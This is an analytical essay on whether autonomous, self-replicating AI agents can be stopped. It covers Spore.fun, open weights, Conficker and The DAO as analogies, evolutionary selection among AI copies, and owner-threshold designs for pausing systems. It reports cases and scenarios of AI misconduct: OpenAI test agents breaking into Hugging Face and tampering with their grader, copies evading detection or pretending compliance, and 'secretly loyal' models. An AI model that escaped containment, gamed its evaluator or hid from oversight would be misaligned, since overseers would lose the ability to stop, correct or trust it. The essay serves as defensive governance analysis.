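An agent can reach the second level only if its expected income covers the cost of running the model, tools, cloud services, transaction fees and failed attempts. Qu and colleagues cite two figures that give a rough idea of how close agents might be to this. Someone reported on LinkedIn that an agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, says that its M2.5 model can run for about a dollar an hour, or about $168 a week. An agent with that income and those costs would have about $32 a week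 left for everything else. But the two figures come from different systems, and a LinkedIn post is weak evidence.

Qu and colleagues themselves describe the economics as an obstacle. In a 2025 test, an agent called Manus completed only 2.5% of freelance projects to a professional standard. Newer models may do better, and an agent needs only one kind of work that pays.

At the third level, the population of copies tends to grow if new copies start faster than people remove old ones. Suppose each copy starts another every five days on average and lasts ten days on average before somebody removes it. The population then grows by about 10% a day. A line that begins with one copy has an even chance of dying out, because someone may remove that copy before it reproduces. For a line that begins with ten copies, the chance is about one in 1,000. What defenders do in the first few days therefore matters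 far more than anything they do later.

Owners also need a way to take back the agent's money and accounts. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) explains how a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip, can prevent this. The agent keeps the private keys to its wallet there, where neither the machine's operator nor the person who launched the agent can read them. The same hardware could also help owners by hiding a model's weights from a host.

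The people who launch an agent can keep a way to regain control of it. According to *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), the makers of an agent called tee_hee_he sealed its account and wallet keys in a trusted execution environment, with a timed release. Qu and colleagues also describe a wallet that the developer shares with all the copies, so that the developer can withdraw the money they need to keep running. They expect such shared wallets to appear before fully independent ones, because developers want a share of the earnings. A group of owners could put the shared wallet under a k-of-n rule, so that any k of the n owners could withdraw the money. They would still have to prevent the agent from opening a second wallet, which it could do without anyone's permission.

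It is hard to say how many independent agents exist. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) counted more than 170,000 agent identities registered under one standard on three blockchains by May 2026, but registration doesn't show that a working agent exists.

### What happened at Spore.fun

The best-documented attempt to let such agents reproduce is Spore.fun, which Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, a provider of protected computing, launched in December 2024. Each agent issued its own cryptocurrency token and paid for its computing with the proceeds. When the token's total value reached $500,000, the software created a child agent with randomly altered settings. An agent that didn't reach the target in time, for example within 14 days, had to delete itself.

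According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), people who held a parent's tokens voted on the characteristics and purpose of its children. As with the Plantoid, whether the parent had any children depended on money rather than on the vote.

In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) followed the agents for four months and interviewed two of the developers. The original agent had two children, named Adam and Eve, who had six children between them. Those six had four, and those four had one. By 18 May 2025, all 13 descendants had stopped running, and only the original remained, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

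The agents were less independent than the project's publicity suggested. Automated traders known as snipers bought up new tokens the moment an agent issued them, which ruined the launch for everyone else. The developers responded with successive patches, which Hu and Rong call crucial to the survival of later generations. The agents also needed accounts on X to attract buyers. X limits each account to 2,400 posts a day, can suspend accounts it considers inauthentic, and requires a verified phone number for accounts that use its developer tools. The developers could also end any agent with a "kill switch".

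Hu and Long (2026), in *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, cite the same experiment as an example of agents that no human could reach in and stop. That is hard to square with the kill switch, although Botao Amber Hu is an author of both papers. (The Long here is Iris Long, not Alexander.)

Spore.fun shows that a program can fund and start its own successors without anyone approving each one. It provides much less evidence about whether people could stop a thriving population of agents, because this one collapsed on its own. All the agents ran on the same language model, so a child agent inherited changed settings but not changed weights.

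### Agents whose owners have died

A system can also lose its owners without escaping, if they die. Hu and Fangting (2026) point out in *Agent Inheritance Protocol* that a blockchain cannot distinguish a dead owner from a sleeping one. The agent keeps running if it earns enough. Otherwise it freezes when its money runs out, and anyone can revive it, even decades later, by sending it more.

Hu and Fangting wrote a fictional technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. If there is no heir, the community votes on a new owner. They then used language models to help them look for ways to defeat their own rule. A thief could bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead and take over the agent, or an heir might have the owner killed. In their last scenario, the agent hires people to pose as its human owner and heir, which satisfies the paperwork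 and in effect lets the agent inherit itself.

No agent is known to have done any of this, and an invented story can't show how likely it is. But a group of owners could face the same underlying problem. If stopping a system requires signatures from three of its five owners, and three of them die or lose their keys, the other two can't stop it. A permission that expires unless three owners renew it would stop the system anyway. Owners who expect a system to outlive them should prefer an expiring permission, although it would also shut down a useful system that people still depend on.

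Some people might want an agent that nobody can stop. Hu and Long built a website where visitors plan agents to carry out their wishes after death. One participant asked for an agent that would keep retouching their photographs forever. The website only simulates the agents. In the proposed design, the returns from a fund would pay for an agent, and relatives could add to the fund. An agent running at $1 an hour would cost $8,760 a year, which a $219,000 fund returning 4% a year could cover indefinitely.

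### Undoing The DAO

A large network of independent hosts once agreed to undo a theft. The DAO was an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain, and its token holders ran it by vote. On 17 June 2016, Buterin (2016) announced in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability* that an attacker was draining the fund through a flaw in its code. The stolen money sat in a second fund, from which the attacker could not withdraw it immediately. Fortune (2016) reported that other hackers took much of the remaining money to keep it safe.

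No company had the power to return the money, so the people who ran Ethereum's computers would have to install new software that rewrote the record, a change known as a hard fork. A week after the attack, Szilágyi (2016) wrote in *DAO Wars* that agreement on something this large had taken a surprising amount of debate. The developers then polled owners of ether, Ethereum's currency, online. Wilcke (2016) stressed in *To fork or not to fork* that neither the Ethereum Foundation nor any other single body could make the decision. The poll would settle the default option in Geth, a widely used Ethereum program.

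Each unit of ether carried one vote, and the fork won by 3.96 million votes to 0.57 million, according to OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles. The fork therefore received 87% of the votes cast. Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done* incorrectly gives this figure as the share of ether holders who voted for it. The 12 million ether at stake were about 15% of the total supply, so turnout was roughly 6% of all ether.

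Miners, who ran the computers that extended the blockchain, also had to choose. *DAO hard-fork voting on ethpool & ethermine* (2016) announced a vote for the members of one mining group. Votes were weighted by computing power, and there was no quorum. The group reserved the right to ignore the result if the new software proved insecure or the group ended up on the losing side.

The fork took place on 20 July, 33 days after the attack and one day before the deadline that Futurism gives. In *Hard Fork Completed*, Buterin (2016) reported that the fork had moved about 12 million ether to a recovery program and that roughly 85% of miners were on the new chain.

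The others kept the old chain going, although Bitcoin Magazine explains that people hope an abandoned chain will die off after a fork. Its supporters called it Ethereum Classic and declared that they were continuing the original blockchain, on which nobody had reversed the theft. In *Onward from the Hard Fork*, Buterin (2016) wrote that the Ethereum Foundation would put its resources into the new chain but had never opposed other people running their own versions.

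The fork worked well as a way to return money because most people cared about the ether on the chain that most others used, but it would have been a poor way to stop an AI system. If 85% of the hosts in the earlier example left, about 150 would remain, three times as many as the system needs. The 33-day delay would also matter, because a population of copies that grows by 10% a day would be about 23 times larger by the end of it.

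### Cleaning up Conficker

The attempt to remove the Conficker computer worm took far longer. The worm began to spread in November 2008 through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed the month before, and it infected millions of privately owned machines. Each infected machine looked for instructions at 250 new web addresses a day, and a later version of the worm generated 50,000 a day. A coalition of companies and researchers registered or blocked these addresses, which largely cut the worm off from whoever wrote it.

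But they couldn't delete it from other people's computers. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found that nearly a million machines were still infected six years later, although the attackers had abandoned the worm. National centres that helped people clean their computers had made no visible difference. Infections even disappeared more slowly than people replaced machines running Windows XP.

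Most of those owners probably never knew they had the worm and had little reason to find out. A large AI model would be easier to notice, since it fills a chip's memory and adds to the electricity bill. On the other hand, nobody was paid to keep Conficker, and the abandoned worm couldn't change its methods, as an agent at the fourth level would. The clean-up shows how long machines can stay infected when each owner has to act and has little reason to, even when nobody is defending the infection.

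### Weights that anyone has downloaded

With open weights, one remaining copy is enough to run the model again. Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded a model and its developer asks them all to delete it. If each person independently has a 99.9% chance of doing so, about ten copies survive on average, and the chance that none survives is about one in 22,000. For an even chance that every copy disappears, each person's chance of failing to delete it could be no more than about one in 14,000, and that includes the chance of overlooking an old backup.

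Deleting a copy of the weights also doesn't prove that it was the only one. People can pass the weights on without telling the developer, and a copy on a disk in a drawer uses no electricity and sends no network traffic that could reveal it.

The developer can remove the model from public websites, which makes new copies harder to find. In some of the Palisade experiments, the agent downloaded a public model instead of copying its own files, so taking that model down would have blocked that route. The developer can also change the licence for later versions. Neither step affects the weights that people already have, and the owners cannot recall those weights by voting to do so later.

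Surviving copies may not behave like the original. Hu and colleagues cite work in which a few hours of further training completely removed an open model's safeguards. Long sees this as an argument for networks in which nobody can extract the weights. Such a network would prevent downloads but keep the No-Off Problem, so its owners still could not shut down the system running on it.

### Where people can still cut a system off

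The usual answer is that a running system needs things that other people control. Hu and colleagues point out that the company behind a closed model can stop an agent instantly by banning its account. This is the strongest form of control, but the company loses it if the agent can switch to an open model that it runs itself.

Other companies can hinder an agent without stopping it. For example, X could have closed Spore.fun's accounts. Hu and Fangting expect that, if nobody can switch off an agent on a blockchain, control will shift to the services around it. Websites can refuse to list it, and companies that issue digital dollars can freeze its funds. Qu and colleagues reply that an agent can spread itself over several providers and countries, so such measures limit how many of these agents there are but can't ensure that there are none. Removing 99% of the agents removes most of the harm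 if the worry is spam or fraud, but not if the worry is one very capable system, which could be among the remaining 1%.

Running costs can also help stop a system, as Spore.fun's 13 failed descendants show. But a system with savings can keep running after its income stops. At a dollar an hour, the original agent's $114,000 would have lasted 13 years if its tokens had kept their value. Creditors also can't permanently stop a system if somebody has kept a copy of its files.

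People have more power over bigger models because these depend on large data centres. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each needs 2,000 gigabytes of fast memory, which takes at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Few people own that many, and those who do can usually find out which customer is using them. Long argues that payment could bring together far more hardware than any company has. He estimates that Bitcoin mining drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, roughly 70 times as much as the 350,000 AI chips that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024 would draw. But Bitcoin miners mostly use specialised machines that can't run a language model, so his comparison shows how much equipment people will buy if it pays, but doesn't show that they already have equipment at home that could run a rogue model.

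Smaller models, including at least one of those that copied themselves at Fudan University, can often run outside large data centres, so closing every large data centre would not remove them.

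## Would a few central owners, or a mixed arrangement, do better?

A company that runs a model only in its own data centres can switch it off without asking anyone, while a network of many paid hosts may have nobody who can (the No-Off Problem). This is one argument for letting only a few central owners decide whether an AI system may be copied or changed. Three scientists have added that AI systems might start to evolve if too many people can copy and alter them.

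### Breeding AI or letting it run wild

Natural selection needs things that reproduce, vary, and pass on differences that affect how well they reproduce. The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026 that AI systems may soon meet these conditions. Their abstract, reprinted in the Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, contrasts "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide what reproduces, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which whatever spreads best in an open environment becomes common. They argue that in an ecosystem, even very simple systems evolve to cheat, deceive and live off others.

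*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, argues that the reproduction of AI systems should stay under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete". The reason it gives is that imperfect control favours systems that evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

Suppose 1,000 copies of a system are loose, and ten have changed in a way that makes them hard to find. Each week people remove 90% of the ordinary copies but only 10% of the hard-to-find ones, and then each remaining copy makes one more copy.

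| Week | Ordinary copies | Hidden copies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 198 | 18 | 216 |
| 2 | 40 | 32 | 72 |
| 3 | 8 | 58 | 66 |
| 4 | 2 | 105 | 107 |
| 5 | 0 | 189 | 189 |

The clean-up seems to go well for three weeks, but by the eighth week there are more copies than at the start, and nearly all of them are hard to find. Control doesn't have to be "complete" in this example, because removing over half of the hidden copies each week would shrink their number. However, another change could make some of them even harder to find. The example also depends on the copies differing. If they were all identical, selection couldn't favor the ones that are harder to find, so the danger comes from replication and self-modification together.

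Farmers have bred animals for thousands of years without losing control of them, but Müller and colleagues think this offers little reassurance about AI. Breeding cows to give more milk doesn't make them better at escaping, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which might well help a system escape.

Central control over reproduction is an older idea in robotics. *Robot Evolution* proposes that evolving robots should reproduce only in a reproduction centre, which could test the offspring, limit how many it builds each day and shut down if something went wrong. This restriction is easier to enforce for robots, which need factories and metal, than for an AI system stored as a file that anybody with a copy can duplicate.

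### Many breeders

Maarten Boudry, a Belgian philosopher, agrees that AI systems breeding in the wild would be dangerous. He had already said so in a paper with Simon Friederich, and the paper's abstract appears in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. But in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* he denies that decentralised copying is the same as breeding in the wild. Countless farmers and dog owners bred today's crops and dogs without a central programme, and they were still breeders. Having many breeders may even help, since people who want different things shape AI systems in different ways and make it less likely that one selfish type takes over.

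Boudry also disputes that current research is close to uncontrolled evolution. Müller and colleagues cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold, as a step in that direction. Boudry replies that people chose the coding tests used to select which agents had offspring. He adds that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming any harder to control.

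This is a good answer to the claim that many owners must produce selfish systems, but it does less to address the risk that one of them lets a system out. If a system can copy itself over the internet, the care taken by other owners is no protection against a careless one. Boudry himself thinks a release will plausibly happen at some point, by accident or through malice. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which viruses have done a lot of damage without causing a catastrophe.

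In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argued in *Reply to Boudry* that society should prepare for the worst of the outcomes experts consider possible, because these include the collapse of human society. They also argued that breeders of complex AI can judge only how a system behaves, and that behavioural tests can miss a rare but catastrophic failure.

Their evidence that the threat is close is weaker than they make it sound. They cite Pan and colleagues for self-replication "without explicit prompting", but that describes only a few cases in that paper. In its main experiment, the researchers told the systems to replicate. They also cite Palisade's tests as examples of "unauthorized self-copying", although Palisade's researchers had asked the agents to break in and copy themselves.

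In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that excessive precaution also does harm, and blames it for deaths from air pollution that nuclear power would have avoided. He also points out that dog breeders judged animals by their behaviour for millennia without understanding genetics. That comparison seems too reassuring, because a hidden fault in a model is present in every copy at once, whereas a dangerous dog bites only a few people.

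Both sides would ban the release of self-replicating agents, so they disagree more about urgency than about policy. Somebody would still have to decide which systems such a ban covers. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest checking whether a system can create new instances, pass on changes, vary, face selection and reach outside resources. They also want developers to record each version's ancestry and to sign versions with signatures they can later revoke. None of this requires a single central owner, since five owners could also sign and revoke versions.

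### When the controllers misjudge

Central control over replication also depends on telling good systems from bad ones. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a mathematical model of what selection favours when people misjudge some systems.

In the model, people reduce the number of copies that a system can make if they judge it to be self-serving. The size of the reduction is the penalty, π. They misjudge a share ε of honest systems and the same share of openly self-serving ones. Systems come in four types, whose growth rates below are relative to a system with no costs or penalties:

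- A self-serving system pays nothing to behave well, but people usually catch it. It grows at 1 − (1 − ε)π.
- A compliant system gives up a fraction c of its growth to help people, and sometimes suffers a penalty by mistake. It grows at (1 − c)(1 − επ).
- A pretender pays a cost to look compliant and always avoids the penalty.
- An escaper pays a cost to copy itself where people have no control.

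In Lo and Zhao's example, compliance costs 10% of growth, pretending costs 15% and escaping costs 20%. People misjudge 10% of systems.

| Penalty | Self-serving | Compliant | Pretending | Escaping | Fastest-growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Self-serving |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Compliant |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Pretending |

Compliance grows fastest only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A smaller penalty doesn't deter self-serving systems, and a larger one harms falsely accused honest systems so much that pretending works better than honesty.

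Judging systems more accurately would raise the upper limit in this example. Closing every escape route would not, because a system already loses less by pretending than by escaping. By the same formulas, if people misjudge fewer than about 5.6% of systems, complying is a system's best option even when they forbid every copy of a system they judge self-serving. If they misjudge more than about 27%, no penalty works.

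This is an argument for having several judges, even under central control. If three people each misjudge 10% of systems independently, their majority verdict is wrong for only 2.8%, which is low enough for the strictest penalty. The advantage mostly disappears if all three rely on the same AI adviser, and extra judges would catch the pretenders only if they also made pretending harder.

Lo and Zhao also calculate what happens when control ends. If helping people reduces a system's growth by 5% and people treat all systems alike, the ratio of compliant to self-serving systems falls to about 8% of its starting value after 50 generations. They chose these growth penalties as illustrations and note that in reality companies and other institutions come between AI systems and selection. The model shows how strict control could backfire, but we can't use it to determine whether today's control does.

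### What a few owners could do with it

Owners who keep an AI system under perfect control might still use it against everybody else.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) imagines a company executive and a few trusted researchers who have unrestricted access to the company's next model and gradually use it to gain power. A coup normally needs many people, any of whom may refuse or reveal the plan. Needing their cooperation works like an informal approval threshold, and AI systems that do their jobs would lower it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes the same point about governments, which today depend on police and soldiers who can refuse an order.

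*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, who worry about "secretly loyal" AI that would appear to serve the public while working for a small group. They think the leaders of AI projects are the most likely to build in such loyalties, especially leaders who have replaced their employees with AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that such a group's power might last, because a regime could store and copy the values of its AI systems, while human supporters can change their minds.

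Nobody has carried out any of these scenarios, but an executive who wanted 10,000 personally loyal copies of an AI system would find them much harder to deploy if people outside the company had to approve each deployment. Those people would need to be independent, since even five approvers would offer no protection if the executive had appointed them. They would also need to detect the copies' loyalty to the executive, which tests could easily miss.

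Long thinks a model trained jointly by many hosts would avoid much of this. A company's training data and methods are trade secrets, so its users can't tell whether somebody has planted harmful behaviour. In the network he proposes, the design, the data and every alteration would be public. No one party could alter the model, because changes would have to go through the group. Smaller countries could contribute chips in return for a share of the ownership, instead of renting a model from abroad.

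Public training would not remove all risk of poisoned models, though he claims it would. The backdoor in xz was in public files for weeks, and a model can learn things that nobody reading its training data would predict.

Whether the group can stop one party from changing the model alone also depends on how it divides its votes. Long would give people ownership in proportion to the computing they contribute, and he notes that large data centres could join. Suppose a network has 100,000 chips and a company joins with 110,000. The company would do 52% of the further training. If votes are proportional to ownership and training continues for long enough, the company could end up deciding alone, even if the network still has thousands of members.

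### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In July this year, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, the site that hosts open models. Lo and Zhao report that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, and that much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. OpenAI was the central owner of the models and ran the test, but it failed to contain them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack several days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out.

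On 18 August, OpenAI then announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models. It needed no vote to do this, whereas Ethereum's users spent weeks arguing about whether to reverse the theft from The DAO. But training is fairly easy to stop because the company controls the machines. The pause would not have stopped a copy running somewhere else.

A group of owners might have done no better at preventing the break-in. The agents got out because the containment failed, and they didn't need anyone's signature to do it. A group with the same containment would have had the same problem, even if it required five signatures instead of one.

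In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its own safety rules, and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is a reasonable argument for the change, since a company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But Anthropic had made the promise to itself, so it could release itself from it. If the change had required approval from outside owners, they might have agreed, but the company would have had to persuade them.

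### An international project with nine founders

Some proposals try to combine central machines with shared permission. The most detailed is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research group Forethought. It defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. It proposes a single project under nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project, and one or more companies would do the technical work.

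The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that keep to the rules, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. Votes would be proportional to shares, so the United States could decide ordinary questions alone. A major decision, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

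The United States could therefore block any major decision but could not pass one alone. The nine founders together would have 67% of the votes, just enough to pass one. If one average-sized founder refused, the others would need support from outside the group.

Companies that buy the shares for sale get no votes. If they bought the whole 23% and those votes disappeared, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 shares, or 67.5%, and could pass the two-thirds test alone. Only the requirement for six founders would restrain it, and the draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* leaves that requirement out. The omission looks like an oversight in what Forethought presents as work in progress, but it would remove most of the protection.

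The treaty's list of major decisions also leaves out starting a new training run. Founders would vote on limits to a model's values and on when to deploy it, but 52% of the votes might be enough to let the current model build its successor. Members would have to adopt a scaling policy by two-thirds of the votes, and that policy could close this gap if it covered such runs.

Forethought would encrypt the weights and divide the key among the founders, for example by Shamir's method, so that six of them would have to agree to decryption. Like any form of secret sharing, this protects a stored file better than a model in daily use. Half of the data centres would be in the United States. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches in case the United States tried to seize the project once it had AGI.

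Forethought admits that the United States might not accept this. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only those. If the eight smaller founders shared half of the chips equally, each could destroy about 6%, which would be more a protest than a way to stop anything. Together, they could destroy half.

Forethought expects this project to make dictatorship less likely than a purely American one would, but also to make decisions more slowly and have more trouble keeping secrets among so many members. Compared with private companies under regulation, it would reduce racing but concentrate power. The proposal's author has become more hesitant about the idea since first writing it, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may solve more of the safety problem than the author had thought.

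### Rival states and their chips

States that don't trust each other enough to share a project might still agree on rules for chips. The proposals for a guarantee processor built into each AI chip would require several states to sign the rules that the chip enforces.

Each state would first have to believe that nobody had hidden a backdoor in the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs each make a guarantee processor to the same specification. Every chip would contain both processors and would lock if their outputs differed, so a backdoor in one would not be enough to break the rules. They think the extra cost would be bearable, for example if security rose from 5% to 10% of the cost of a chip. Alternatively, each bloc could build the sealed enclosures for the other bloc's chips, since it would want them to be strong.

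A state that wanted to leave could attack the chips it already has. Petrie and Aarne point out that it could do this openly, with thousands of experts looking for a flaw it could exploit across its whole stock. It could also secretly make chips without the processor, or stockpile ordinary ones before the rules take effect. No number of required signatures would prevent this, because those chips would not check for any.

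Aarne and Petrie propose registering chip factories, AI chips and large data centres, and relying on intelligence agencies to look for secret ones. The main deterrent would be retaliation by the other states. A country with its own advanced chip industry could leave much more easily than one that imports its chips, so the rules would constrain importers most.

This supervision also creates a new central power. David Dalrymple, who first proposed such chips, wanted them to work without any authority knowing who owned them or where they were. His rules would have barred later rules from adding reporting of either. Petrie and colleagues concluded that important parts of this vision are probably infeasible at first, for technical and political reasons.

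A state could also use a shared chip as a weapon. Petrie and Aarne warn that it might hide a fault in the mechanism to disable its rivals' chips on a signal or quietly corrupt their calculations. If one processor gave false outputs, the two-processor design would detect this and lock the chip. Either bloc could therefore stop the other's machines, even though it couldn't approve anything alone.

### Many to permit, one to stop

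Owners could adopt this asymmetry on purpose. For example, they could require three of five owners to approve a new copy or a change, set a waiting period before it takes effect, and let any one owner stop it during that period or afterwards. Unlike a rule that requires all five to approve, this wouldn't let an owner on a long flight hold up a repair by failing to sign, but an owner who thinks something is wrong could still intervene.

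This makes it much harder to win over just enough people. If a system persuades each owner with probability 0.6 and every unpersuaded owner objects, its chance of success falls from 68% to 8%. If unpersuaded owners notice the problem only half the time, the chance still falls to 29%.

But one owner can also stop a system for bad reasons. An owner might work for a competitor or want a bribe to lift the stop, and a thief would need to steal only one owner's key. Honest mistakes also become more likely as the number of owners grows. If each owner has a 2% chance of wrongly stopping the system in a given month, at least one of five owners will do so in about 10% of months, and at least one of 100 owners in 87%. If any one of many owners could stop the system, it would be off most of the time.

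One remedy is to make each stop expire. Any owner could stop the system for three days, say, and three of the five would have to agree to keep it off for longer. If the system earns $1 million a year, a three-day stop costs about $8,200, so an owner trying to extort money couldn't demand much more than that. The group would also need to limit how often each owner can stop the system, or a stubborn owner could renew the stop every three days.

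Suppose each of five owners has a 50% chance of noticing a real danger unaided. If three of them have to notice it before the system stops, it stops only half the time. With the temporary stop, one owner can stop the system, and the others then have three days to examine the evidence. If each of them recognises a real danger 80% of the time, the longer stop goes ahead in 96% of cases overall. If the owners make mistakes at the rate above and each is fooled by a false alarm 10% of the time, there would be a short unnecessary stop about every ten months and a long one about every 17 years. These probabilities are guesses, and the calculation assumes that the owners judge independently.

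A stop should also be easy to reverse. A founder in Forethought's milder version can act only by destroying its chips, so it may wait too long for fear of making a very expensive mistake. Pausing the machines and keeping the weights under seal would make caution less expensive.

The owners also need to define which changes one owner can block. If one owner can block any change, a system could persuade that owner to block a new version with stricter safeguards, and the old version would keep running. It is safer if any one owner can pause a system, withdraw its permissions or restore an earlier approved version, but can't stop the others from doing the same.

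Letting a stop expire after three days protects owners from a wrongful stop, but it also helps a dangerous system that can keep the owners from talking to each other for that long. To prevent this, the three days could start only when enough of the other owners have confirmed that they received the objection. An owner could then prolong the stop by refusing to confirm, so the group would need to accept confirmations from any three of the five instead of waiting for everybody.
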